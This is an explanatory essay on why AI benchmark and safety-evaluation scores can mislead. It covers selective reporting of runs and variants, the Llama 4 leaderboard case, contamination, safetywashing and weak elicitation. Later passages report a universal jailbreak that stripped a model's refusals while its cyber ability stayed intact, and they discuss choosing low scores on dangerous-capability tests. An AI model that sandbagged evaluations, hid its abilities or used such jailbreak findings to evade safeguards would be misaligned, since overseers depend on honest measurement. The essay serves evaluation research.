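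They submitted models of their own to estimate the possible gain. Several of them worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard, so they had both access and a stake in the result. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

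The site computes scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each AI model a strength θ and sets the chance that model *i* beats model *j* at θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ). The published score is 1000 + 400 × log₁₀ θ, so a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning, and a lead of 50 means winning about 57% of the time.

Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation in which testing 20 differing variants and keeping the best raised the expected score by about 50 points, but a summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten variants. According to a formula in their appendix, the best of *N* identical copies will exceed the true value by roughly σ√(2 ln *N*), where σ is the score's standard error. After 3,000 votes σ is about 6.3 points, so the best of 50 identical copies would gain about 18. If the variants also differ in true quality, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the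 paper puts the gain at about 56. That standard deviation is illustrative, and nobody has measured it for a real family of models.

### The dispute over the size of the gain

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected much of this. It said the simulated gain depended on a spread that the researchers had picked arbitrarily. LMArena's own analysis estimated that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each would add about 11 points, and that the effect would shrink towards zero as new votes came in after release. It argued that the two identical copies' scores did not really differ, because their confidence intervals overlapped. It also denied favouring big companies, saying that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere itself test nine.

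The two sides' estimates are closer than they sound. The formula in the paper's appendix is an approximation that gives too high a value for small *N*. The exact expected maximum of 50 draws is about 2.25 standard errors above the mean, or 14 points, which is not far from LMArena's 11. LMArena is also right that the difference between 1052 and 1069 is within the noise, but the experiment illustrates how a developer that can submit twice and keep the higher score can use that noise to gain rank.

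Where the variants really differ, most of the gain is real. With the paper's illustrative spread of 20 points, the exact calculation for 50 variants gives a gain of about 47 points. About 43 of those would reflect a version that voters truly prefer, and about 4 would be luck, which new votes would remove. LMArena likewise argues that a substantial boost has to come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is a good thing.

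The programmer Simon Willison found the reply disappointing for a different reason. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) wanted a footnote on each top-ranked model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and the scores of those it never released. Even if the winner deserves its score, these figures would help readers distinguish a model family that scores well in every version from one that did so once in 21 attempts.

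LMArena's defence depends on the developer releasing the version that won. With Llama 4, Meta had not done that.

### The Llama 4 version that was ranked but not released

Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025. Willison's post *Llama 4* quotes the launch text, which credited the Maverick model with an excellent balance of performance and cost and mentioned that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. The downloadable version was a different model. LMArena added it a few days later, and by April 12 it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The article cautions that the scores of neighbouring models often differ only marginally, so a drop of 30 places may exaggerate the gap between the two versions.

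LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version. The version's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena adjusted for style, the model fell from second to fifth. LMArena wrote that Meta should have made clear that the version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

Meta had labelled the model "Experimental", and the site's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. But readers were not told that the score did not apply to the model they could download. Meta told reporters that it experimented with many variants, and it denied having trained on test sets. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team "used different models for different benchmarks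 to give better results", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. This is one person's account, though a senior one's, and it extends beyond the leaderboard to a set of scores that no single model had achieved.

Authentication could have caught part of this. If the leaderboard had published a hash of the ranked model's weights, anyone could have compared it with the hash of the downloadable model and seen that they differed. But the hash would have revealed nothing about the other 26 variants.

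LMArena, now called Arena, has since changed its rules. Under the April 30, 2026 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, any model tested anonymously keeps a "preliminary" mark until enough people have voted on it after its public release. LMArena had at first promised this mark only for developers that tested more than ten models in parallel. A developer that wants a score listed shortly before release must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if it differs. The current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules and still lets developers test several variants and get the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be published permanently and for a public limit on the number of variants, such as three at a time, but the policy includes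 neither.

### Choosing a run, a version or a stopping point

The Arena dispute shows why an overseer needs to know whether the developer chose among repeated runs of one model or among different versions. If it chose among runs, the difference between the selected score and the average is luck, and a new run would probably not repeat it. If it chose among versions, part of the difference is real but applies only to the selected version. A safety score of 21 from an unusually weak version would be fair evidence about that version but poor evidence about a stronger one that the developer put on sale.

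A developer can also choose when to stop training and which of the model's saved copies, called checkpoints, to test or release. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for AI systems that defend computer networks, one training set-up trailed another on all four random seeds after 100 training updates and led on all four after 200. Reporting either result alone would have been accurate, but the two reports would have led readers to opposite conclusions about which set-up was better.

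A developer can also choose when to stop testing. The developer in the hypothetical case might repeat the test until it passes. With an 11% chance of passing each time, this would take about nine runs on average. The last log would be genuine, and the developer might honestly think of the earlier runs as practice.

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the effect of several such choices on 2,047 datasets. The study used simple programs that sort rows of a table into two groups, with accuracy measured on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Reporting the best of ten random seeds raised the score by 0.045 on average. Using the test results to choose among configurations raised it by 0.040, and using them to decide when to stop training raised it by 0.008. Roth estimates that about 90% of the inflation from selection was noise. The gain from picking seeds vanished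 once a dataset had 5,000 rows, but some of the gain from picking configurations remained even at 100,000 rows, because some configurations really were better. It is an open question how far the sizes of these effects carry over to language models, but as in the Arena arithmetic, more data removes the luck and leaves the real differences.

Selection can also be harmless, and researchers can check whether it was. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a choice among eight checkpoints. The researchers randomly split their 100 test prompts in half 200 times, each time choosing the best checkpoint on one half and scoring it on the other. The scores on the halves not used for selection matched the reported ones, so picking a checkpoint had not inflated the results. The researchers also disclosed that in one setting they had reported a different checkpoint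 from the one this procedure selected, so readers could judge the choice.

### Upwards for marketing, downwards for danger

A company benefits from a high score when it advertises a model's abilities, but from a low score when the test measures a dangerous ability and a high score would trigger costly safeguards or delay a release. In the hypothetical case, it could use the 27 runs for both purposes. The highest score would be about 39 and the lowest about 21, so a sales brochure could report almost twice as many solved tasks as the safety report, with valid signatures for both scores.

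Which scores a developer has an incentive to report depends on the test. A high score is reassuring on a test of how reliably a model refuses harmful requests. A company that sells its model to security teams may also want a high score for hacking. Developers can act against the incentive, as OpenAI did when it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level even though this meant extra work and delay.

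There is some evidence against widespread selection of scores in marketing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' estimated abilities on benchmarks that frontier developers have publicly reported with their abilities on benchmarks that none of them has. If developers were tuning their models to the reported tests or publishing only flattering scores, the models should look stronger on those tests. The analysis found no statistically significant sign of this. However, it uses a coarse division, counting a benchmark as reported if even one leading developer has ever published a score on it, and it could easily miss a few points of luck in individual scores. It also covers general abilities, where developers have an incentive to score high, so it says little about whether anyone selects low scores on tests of dangerous abilities.

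### Why selection in safety tests would be hard to see

The Llama 4 case came to light under unusually favourable conditions. Meta's private variants were answering questions from the public, so outsiders could ask each one who had made it. The downloadable model was also available for direct comparison. Even then, the private variants' scores were not made public.

Developers usually test for dangerous abilities internally, on models whose weights are secret, and the public never uses the unreported versions. An outsider who suspects that a score of 21 out of 100 is the lowest of many can't rerun the test. They also can't tell from the score itself, because some models really do solve only 21 of 100 tasks. They would need the developer's internal run records or an account from someone who worked there.

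Those records might not contain the answer either. The audit of the network-defence benchmark found that the public repository did not record how long the released model had trained or how its makers had chosen that checkpoint. Nothing suggests that the makers hid this information. People often don't write such things down and may not remember them a year later.

Developers also have good reasons to discard runs. Servers crash, tools fail to load, and people set time limits too short. OpenAI was right to replace Astra's misconfigured HealthBench results. But the reported results become biased when people look for mistakes more carefully after an unwelcome result than after a welcome one. Suppose the hypothetical developer accepts any score below 25 but treats a higher one as a possible malfunction and repeats the test once. The chance of a passing log rises from 11% to 21%, although everyone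 involved believes they are fixing a bug. This is especially risky in a test of dangerous abilities, because a broken tool usually lowers the score, which makes the run look like a welcome result that nobody needs to check.

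## Does a genuine score on this benchmark answer the overseer's question?

Suppose the hypothetical developer did only one run, reported it in full and made no mistakes. The model solved 21 of the 100 cyberattack tasks, and the regulator knows that no other logs exist. The regulator is worried about an attack on a hospital, in which someone gets in with a stolen password, moves from computer to computer for several days and locks the patient records. In each task, however, the model has to exploit a flaw in a single program, and none involves a network or a stolen password. The score is accurate for single programs, but it isn't direct evidence of whether the model could carry out the hospital attack.

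A genuine score may still not measure what the overseer wants to know. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) uses the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a benchmark score supports claims about the thing people want to measure. The paper divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the right one. A signed log can prove what happened in the task and how the grader applied the metric, but deciding whether school word problems are a good measure of mathematical reasoning takes argument and further evidence.

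Benchmark papers often give no evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it claims to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53% of the papers presented such evidence, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers research benchmarks up to 2024, so the figures may differ for companies' own tests of dangerous abilities.

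### Tasks that differ from the feared act

Fewer than one in ten of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks. Most used simplified or invented ones, which are cheaper to run and easier to grade, but simplifying a task can remove the part that matters. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from a no-calculator mathematics exam. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles larger ones.

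Biology tests have a similar problem. Making a biological weapon takes practical laboratory work, but many of the tests are multiple-choice. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes many questions in WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, as closer to a science quiz than to real tasks. This may be because WMDP's makers designed it for a different purpose, which was to help researchers make models "unlearn" dangerous information.

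The people in a test can also differ from the people an overseer is worried about. OpenAI reported that its model o1-preview was much more useful than Google for helping trained experts plan an attack. The blog post *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* argues that this result doesn't show whether the model could help a novice, who would probably need coaching and troubleshooting during the laboratory work.

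More realistic tests are more relevant but can be harder to interpret. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, assessed an unreleased model that outscored all of its human experts. The results were less conclusive when the model had to carry out tasks. In a protein-design exercise, it refused so many requests that the assessors could analyse only part of its ability.

The answer format can affect which models do well. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. On a set of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. An overseer therefore can't assume that a multiple-choice result would hold if the model had to write out an answer.

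### Tests that are too easy or too hard

A test can cover the right subject and still fail to separate safe models from dangerous ones. If every recent model scores close to 100%, the benchmark is saturated, and even a perfect score doesn't distinguish a model from the others. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), 11 of 13 models solved at least 45 of 52 standard engineering problems, and four solved them all. The researchers then built a harder set of 25 problems, on which scores ranged from 0 to 25. The harder set separated strong models from weak ones, but seven models solved at least 22, and with so few problems those scores are too close to rank. A model that solved 23 could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 75% to 98%.

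Epoch AI found that most of the multiple-choice biology benchmarks whose results companies publish had saturated too. In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts, but they later clearly surpassed them. Tests of good behaviour also saturate. *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's system card for a model that can use a computer, reports near-perfect scores on the company's standard test of refusing forbidden requests and says the test is too saturated to show small changes in safety.

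The conclusion a score supports depends on whether the test is easier or harder than the attack the overseer fears. If the test is easier and relies on the same skills, a model that fails it probably can't carry out the attack, but a model that passes might or might not be dangerous. If the test is harder, passing is strong evidence of danger, while failing is weak evidence of safety. For example, Astra solved none of Irregular's seven "Elite" challenges, but a model with a one-in-three chance of solving each would fail all seven about 6% of the time.

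An easy test stops being useful for ruling out danger once models pass it. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gives an example. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that its version of LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, was saturated and no longer a valid way to rule out danger. In its report on Claude 4, Anthropic did not repeat this warning and said only that the models were below the threshold.

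### No stated danger score: OpenAI's biology tests for o3

In the hypothetical case, solving 25 tasks triggers extra safeguards, but many real reports give no such threshold. Zach Stein-Perlman, whose website AI Lab Watch tracks AI companies' safety practices, made this criticism in June 2025 after reading the reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

OpenAI's report on its model o3 was one of the main examples. OpenAI said its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the results and found o3 below the "High" threshold in biology, which a model reaches if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI also said several of its biology tests showed its models to be "on the cusp" of this ability.

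The report gave results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as nearing saturation. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially beat human experts. OpenAI did not explain how these scores supported its conclusion that o3 was below the threshold, or which scores would have changed its mind. According to Stein-Perlman, the results seemed to suggest that o3 had dangerous abilities, and certainly did not rule them out.

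OpenAI could reasonably have answered that troubleshooting questions are a poor measure of whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory, so even expert-level scores don't prove danger. But in that case, the tests can't show that the model is safe either. Whether or not one accepts that argument, the conclusion had to depend on other evidence or on judgement that the published report did not explain. The advisory group may well have had good reasons, since the public saw only part of what it reviewed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compares o3's report with those on Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and notes that all three were relatively detailed for their time.

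Stein-Perlman found the same gap in cybersecurity. OpenAI said its models did not succeed often enough at professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. But its Deep Research model had solved 70% of them, and the company did not say what percentage would be enough. Google DeepMind's scores were low enough to suggest safety, but it also did not say what score would be dangerous. Anthropic said it had ruled out dangerous cyber abilities, but Stein-Perlman found its reasoning very unclear. For its biology tests, Anthropic mentioned many thresholds, mostly without explaining what they meant, and Stein-Perlman called at least two of them absurd. So besides publishing a threshold, the hypothetical regulator should be able to explain why solving 25 tasks is dangerous and solving 24 is not.

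OpenAI does not appear to have replied directly to this analysis. That same month, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that expert input informs its estimates of when a model crosses into the High level. It also said it was investing in laboratory studies of how well novices perform harmless substitute tasks. Such studies would measure something much closer to the feared act.

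OpenAI's reasoning then became more cautious. For ChatGPT agent, released later in 2025, OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High anyway. It reasoned similarly about Astra's cyber abilities in August 2026. Under this approach, an ambiguous result leads to more protection. Under its 2026 governance framework, OpenAI also uses model reports to state the conditions under which a safety justification would fail, which is close to what Stein-Perlman had asked for. But these conditions are useful to an overseer only if they are specific enough to check.

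### Questions the model has already seen

A model may also score well because of contamination, which Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, defines as exposure to benchmark data during training. This exposure can let the model memorise the answers. OpenAI suspected that this was behind Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench.

The effect of contamination on safety depends on the kind of test. If the hypothetical model remembered the solutions to six of its 21 solved tasks, it solved only 15 by skill, and the regulator would overestimate the danger from new flaws. Contamination is more worrying in a test of how often a model refuses harmful requests, because a model could learn to refuse the exact requests in the test and still comply with similar ones. A genuine score of 100% would then give false reassurance.

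Researchers can look for memorisation by changing details that shouldn't matter. Kearns cites several studies in which rephrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem drastically shifted scores. But a drop in score after such a change doesn't prove contamination, because a model can be sensitive to wording even when it has never seen the question.

Keeping the questions private reduces the risk of contamination but makes the test harder for outsiders to judge. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes this dilemma for legal benchmarks. Test makers risk contamination if they publish everything, but if they publish only selected findings, readers can't check them. An enclave can keep the questions secret from the developer, but someone the overseer trusts still has to read them.

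### What a model can do and what it reliably does

Even with unseen, well-chosen questions, a single percentage can hide the difference between ability and reliability. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) built a benchmark to measure that difference and tested 18 models on it. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into 136 families of four close variants.

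The benchmark has several scoring rules:

- **pass@1** is the share of questions that the model gets right on a single try.
- **Family pass@4** gives the model credit if it can solve the variants in a family within four tries.
- **Family pass⁴** requires the model to get all four variants right on all four tries, 16 correct answers in total.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and 100% on family pass@4, so they could answer every family of questions. But they averaged only 85.8% on family pass⁴. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

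If a model had a 97% chance of getting each answer right and its mistakes fell at random, it would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The best models did considerably better, which suggests their mistakes were concentrated in certain families. An average over all the questions would hide these weak spots.

Each question family grew out of a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the 85.8% does not estimate how reliable these models are in everyday use. Most of the questions include pictures, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Many of those mistakes would be irrelevant to an overseer worried about a model that attacks networks by typing commands. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that Google keeps 432 of the 544 questions private, partly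 to reduce contamination.

The score an overseer needs depends on the decision. The model in the earlier example averages 30 of the 100 cyberattack tasks because it always solves 20 and solves another 20 half the time. With four tries at each task, it would solve about 39 at least once and about 21 every time. All three numbers are accurate, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so the regulator should look at the 39. A bank that wants to use the model to test its own defences would care more about the 21.

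Reliability matters most for safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke as saying that 99% would not be enough for detecting and preventing harmful use, and that the company needed "near perfection". If a filter independently blocks each harmful request with 99% probability, someone who sends 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

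A model's unreliability is also poor evidence that it is harmless, because a model that sometimes miscounts coffee mugs may still be able to break into a computer.

Humanity's First Exam covers only single questions and answers, and AI can be less reliable on long tasks. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a study in which an AI agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed on eight runs in a row. They also ran their own set of everyday tests daily for two weeks in August 2026, and the three best models often swapped places. A signed score from release day may therefore not match what a user gets later.

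### Safety benchmarks that track general ability

A developer may present a higher score on a safety benchmark as evidence that its new model is safer. But the model may simply be more capable, since capable models tend to score higher on most tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how common this was among the models of the time. They used the term for presenting improvements in ability as improvements in safety, intentionally or not.

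To measure general ability, they took models' scores on 12 ability benchmarks and rescaled them so that each benchmark had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted sum of the scores on which the models differed most. For 26 chat models, this one number captured about 71% of the variation. Finally, they compared the models' ranking by general ability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means they are reversed.

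| Safety benchmark | Subject | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Everyday moral judgements | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common false beliefs | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversations that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
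| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, the ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. The models' ranking on TruthfulQA was therefore closer to their ranking on general ability than their rankings on any two ability benchmarks usually were to each other. Sycophancy, by contrast, got worse as models became more capable. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation shows only that a benchmark measures something other than general ability, not that the benchmark is good.

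Benchmark scores can still be useful when they correlate highly with general ability. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better in that respect, whatever the cause. But an overseer who wants to know whether a developer's safety work had any effect would have to compare the model with others of similar ability.

In later work, Kearns argues that the main component in such analyses is largely a proxy for model size. Ren and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since correlations with training compute were mostly similar to correlations with ability. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more strongly with ability benchmarks than with other benchmarks on the same safety subject. Bias benchmarks often hardly agreed with one another.

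Accuracy on BBQ, one of the most widely reported bias scores, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may pick John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish the two. Desai and colleagues point out that BBQ is often the only bias benchmark in recent commercial releases.

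They caution that weak agreement doesn't prove that safety benchmarks are badly made, because safety may consist of many largely unrelated properties. If so, an overseer who sees a good score on one safety benchmark still has to test the other properties.

### The case for standard benchmarks

One reason not to replace standard benchmarks with a new test for each danger is that different people can run the same benchmark on different models. Kearns notes that most standard benchmarks are public, so others can reproduce and check the results. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a case in which outside researchers measured 65.2% on MMLU for a Gemini model, while Google had reported 71.8%. Because the benchmark was public, outsiders could discover the difference and start looking for its cause.

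A standard set of tests also limits a developer's freedom to choose favourable ones. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release* (2024), the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan noted that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3, and wondered whether the new model did worse on the others. Readers could notice the omission only because there was an expected list. If a company reports only tests it designed itself, outsiders don't know what is missing.

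Chan still regards a good benchmark score as positive evidence, especially when the gap between two models is large. A difference of less than one percentage point, such as 86.8% against 86.4% on MMLU, probably means very little.

The hypothetical regulator could keep the 100 standard tasks to compare the model with earlier ones, and add 20 exercises on a copy of a hospital network. The new exercises would need a separate threshold. If the model solved 21 of the standard tasks and broke into the copied network in 8 of the 20 exercises, its combined score would be 29 out of 120, or about 24%, which would still stay below a single threshold of 25%.

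## Did the test draw out what the model can do?

A model can fail a well-chosen task because of a problem that an attacker would quickly fix. Suppose the engineer who tested the hypothetical model forgot to give it a debugger, a tool for pausing a program and inspecting its memory. The model solved 21 of the 100 cyberattack tasks, and the signed log correctly lists the tools it had. A criminal using the same model could install a debugger in a few minutes and might get it to solve many more.

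Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. A model's score on a test of dangerous abilities depends partly on elicitation, so a low score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A model that breaks into a program has shown that it can, unless it remembered the solution or exploited a fault in the test. A failure is harder to interpret because either the model or the test setup may have caused it. The log shows that the model can solve at least 21 tasks, but the regulator needs to know that it can't solve 25.

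Testers can often raise a score without changing the tasks. They can write clearer prompts, which affected the Llama model's MMLU scores, or add tools, or allow more attempts. They can also give the model more compute to reason for longer or take more steps. Refusals can lower a score, because developers train models to decline dangerous requests and graders usually count a refusal as a failure. Someone who has the model's weights can also train it further on similar tasks, which may turn occasional successes into regular ones.

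### One attempt or ten

Suppose the hypothetical model always solves 10 of the 100 tasks, solves each of another 22 half the time and never solves the other 68. With one attempt at each task, it solves an average of 21 (10 + 11). Its score is below the regulator's limit of 25 about 93% of the time.

Now suppose the developer allows ten attempts at each task and counts the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The chance of failing any given one of the 22 uncertain tasks all ten times is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand, so the model will almost certainly solve all 22 and score 32.

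| Attempts per task | Average number of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0 |
| 2 | 26.5 |
| 3 | 29.3 |
| 5 | 31.3 |
| 10 | 32.0 |

Both logs are genuine, and neither developer has hidden a run or picked a lucky one. A second attempt is enough to raise the average above the limit.

The number of attempts the regulator should ask for depends on what happens to an attacker who fails. If the attacker can keep trying, ten may be realistic, or even too few. If a failed attempt alerts the defenders, one or two may be more realistic. Repeated attempts also help less when the user can't recognise a success. For example, a novice who gets ten different laboratory protocols from a model may not know which one works.

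Zach Stein-Perlman's 2025 analysis for AI Lab Watch criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for allowing only one attempt on tests of AI research ability, since real users can often retry or choose the best of several outputs. Google DeepMind also allowed only one attempt at first, and reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of this kind. When it recalculated the score with several attempts, it got about 0.72.

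Anthropic had planned to allow ten attempts and count any success as a pass. It reasoned that if a model solves a task 10% of the time, someone could probably improve the model to succeed much more often without great difficulty. This is a reason to count rare successes even when an attacker would get only one chance, because the attacker could improve the model beforehand.

### Project Naptime

The best-known example of weak elicitation, from 2024, involves CyberSecEval 2, a Meta benchmark that included tests of finding and exploiting memory errors in small programs. A passing score was 1.00. The best published scores were 0.05 on the "buffer overflow" tests, in which the model must write past the end of a block of memory, and 0.24 on the "advanced memory corruption" tests. Meta's researchers concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

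Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically difficult. The test gave the model a whole source file and required a single answer in a fixed format, without reasoning written out first. Human researchers form an idea, test it, look at the result and try again. So Glazunov and Brand built Project Naptime, which gave the model a code browser, a debugger, a way to run Python scripts and a tool for submitting solutions, which the system checked automatically. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps.

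They ran the same benchmark with both set-ups. These are their results for GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model:

| Set-up | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, after a correction to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

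On the buffer overflow tests, the new set-up mattered more than the extra attempts. On the memory corruption tests, neither change did much alone, but together they more than doubled the score. A tester who tried the tools with one attempt, saw a gain of 0.04 and removed them would have missed most of the improvement.

The wording of the prompt could matter as much as the tools. Meta didn't mention in its prompt for the buffer overflow tests that the model had to exploit a flaw, and Glazunov and Brand at first left the prompt unchanged. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 with Naptime and 20 attempts. After they added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability, it scored up to 0.72.

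Part of the headline improvement on the memory corruption tests, from 0.24 to 0.76, came from an added tool and a flaw in the tests. Glazunov and Brand had added AddressSanitizer, which makes a program crash visibly when it misuses memory. This alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score on a single attempt, from 0.16 to 0.32. Some of the programs also crashed if the model entered a character that wasn't a letter or a digit, which was much easier than the intended solution. When Glazunov and Brand removed this flaw, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. Without Naptime, it fell only from 0.42 to 0.32. The extra elicitation had also given the model more chances to find the shortcut, so an overseer who sees a score jump after extra effort should still check how the model solved the tasks.

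Not every model benefited from Naptime. On the buffer overflow tests, the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 with Meta's prompt and 0.21 with Naptime, each with 20 attempts. Glazunov and Brand found that smaller models had trouble combining several tools reliably. A set-up that doesn't help one model can therefore help its successor a lot, and a developer that reuses last year's test settings may miss that improvement.

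Glazunov and Brand thought the models still needed substantial progress before they could help much with security researchers' daily work, and did not conclude that the models were dangerous. Stein-Perlman likewise agrees with Meta that its model lacked dangerous cyber abilities, but thinks the model's low scores were no reason to believe this.

Cybersecurity tests have since adopted much of what Naptime had to add. ExploitBench, for example, gives models debugging tools and five attempts per flaw. *ExploitGym*, another newer benchmark, tests AI agents on exploitation, which in modern software can mean combining several techniques and getting past built-in defences. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on OpenAI's internal capture-the-flag challenges. On ExploitBench, Sol's score had passed 70% and showed no clear sign of levelling off. The tests are harder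 and the models much stronger, but a score from one setting is still a lower bound on what a model can do.

### The same model in two laboratories

Naptime compared an outside team's results with those of the benchmark's makers. Stein-Perlman found a similar gap between Anthropic's results and those of METR, an outside evaluator, on part of RE-Bench, a set of software tasks from AI research. Anthropic reported scores of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for the older Sonnet 3.6, but METR had previously obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks.

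In Anthropic's results, the new model scored 0.03 higher than the old one, but METR's score for the old model was 0.30 higher than Anthropic's. A reader with only Anthropic's figures could have concluded that both models were fairly weak at this work and that progress was slow. Signed logs from both laboratories would have confirmed all three scores without explaining why the two results for the old model differed.

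Anthropic warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse and accepted that there might be a good reason, but thought Anthropic should have explained it. We can't tell from the figures how Sonnet 3.7 would have done in METR's set-up. It might have gained as much as the older model or much less, and the only way to find out would be to run it there.

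### More thinking time, fewer refusals

A developer can show how effort affects performance by reporting results at several settings instead of one. OpenAI did this for the preview of GPT-5.6, publishing curves that show how performance changes with reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does on a problem. If a curve is still rising at the highest effort tested, the last score is probably not the model's limit.

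In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that it tests abilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". Using the maximum is sensible, but the result is an upper bound only if everything else stays the same, because more attempts or better tools could raise it. According to thezvi, the GPT-5.6 family has a setting beyond "Max", called "Ultra", in which the model can start other agents to work on parts of a problem.

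Refusals can completely hide an ability. In guidance for outside evaluators, OpenAI distinguishes between testing what a model can do and testing how well its safeguards work. It also wants evaluators to explain how they checked whether refusals obscured the result. If the hypothetical model declines 15 of its 100 tasks, those refusals are favorable evidence about its safeguards, but they are not evidence that it couldn't do the tasks.

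This happened in OpenAI's own biology tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on questions about laboratory troubleshooting and practical know-how. In thezvi's reading of the system card, the main obstacle seems to have been refusals. After correction for refusals, GPT-5.5 and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra both exceeded the expert threshold. SecureBio avoided the problem by testing a version of Sol without guardrails, which scored higher than any earlier model on many biology benchmarks.

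Testing the model with its refusals, as the public gets it, is enough only as long as nobody gets around them. A prompt that does so is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works for many different requests. OpenAI measured how much ability a model keeps under one by running GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. With the best jailbreak OpenAI had found and no blocking, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. The jailbreak therefore removed the refusals while barely reducing the model's ability. With OpenAI's safeguards in place, the attack succeeded on 10% of the tasks at first and on none after further work.

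### When has a tester tried hard enough?

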